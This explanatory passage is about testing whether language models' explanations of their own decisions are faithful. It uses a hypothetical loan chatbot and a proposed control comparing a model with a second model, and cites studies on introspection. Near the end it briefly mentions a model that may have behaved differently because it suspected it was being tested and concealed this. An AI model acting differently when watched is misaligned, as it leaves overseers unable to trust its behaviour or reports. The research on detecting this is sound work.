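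Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because they only work on models that follow the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes Anthropic's statement that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the test used. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two measures of faithfulness to select models' explanations of their own answers, and found that the measures could disagree substantially. A high score on one test therefore does not show that an explanation would score well on another.

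### A control for self-knowledge

If the chatbot rejects the edited application on the re-run, its claim was false. If it approves the application, the claim was true, but the edit may have come from general information about how loan decisions usually work rather than information about the chatbot itself.

Suppose chatbot A approves scores of at least 100 and chatbot B approves scores of at least 110. Both refuse the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25. If A suggests savings of 36, the score is 112 and both would approve, so the edit's success is not evidence that A knows anything specific to itself. If A suggests 30, only A would approve. Small edits are therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than large ones.

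Researchers could adapt the comparison that Binder and colleagues used for self-prediction:

1. Train A and B on the same record of A's past decisions.
2. Ask both for the smallest edit that would change A's decision on new applications.
3. Run A on all the edits in new conversations.
4. Compare how often A's edits and B's edits of the same size succeed.

If A's edits succeed more often than B's, A probably has privileged access to its own rule. As with self-prediction, the test is stricter if B is nearly identical to A. Researchers could also retrain A to require a score of 110, without giving it any examples of explanations. If A has this access, the savings it suggests should then rise from 30 to 35.

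Related controls have given mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those from other model families, from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of themselves and of each other, each model predicted the other's reactions to edits as well as the other predicted its own.

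*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a trained model explained its own current behaviour better than a second model trained to explain it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model generally needs less data to learn to describe its own internal features than another model needs to learn to describe those same features. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than at predicting that of other models.

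The refused applicant doesn't need this control, because re-running the model is enough to show whether savings of 30 would have led to approval. The control matters more when nobody can run the counterfactual cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested but never said so. No simple edit to the prompt removes that suspicion and leaves everything else unchanged, so an investigator who asks the model about it needs some other reason to trust the answer.
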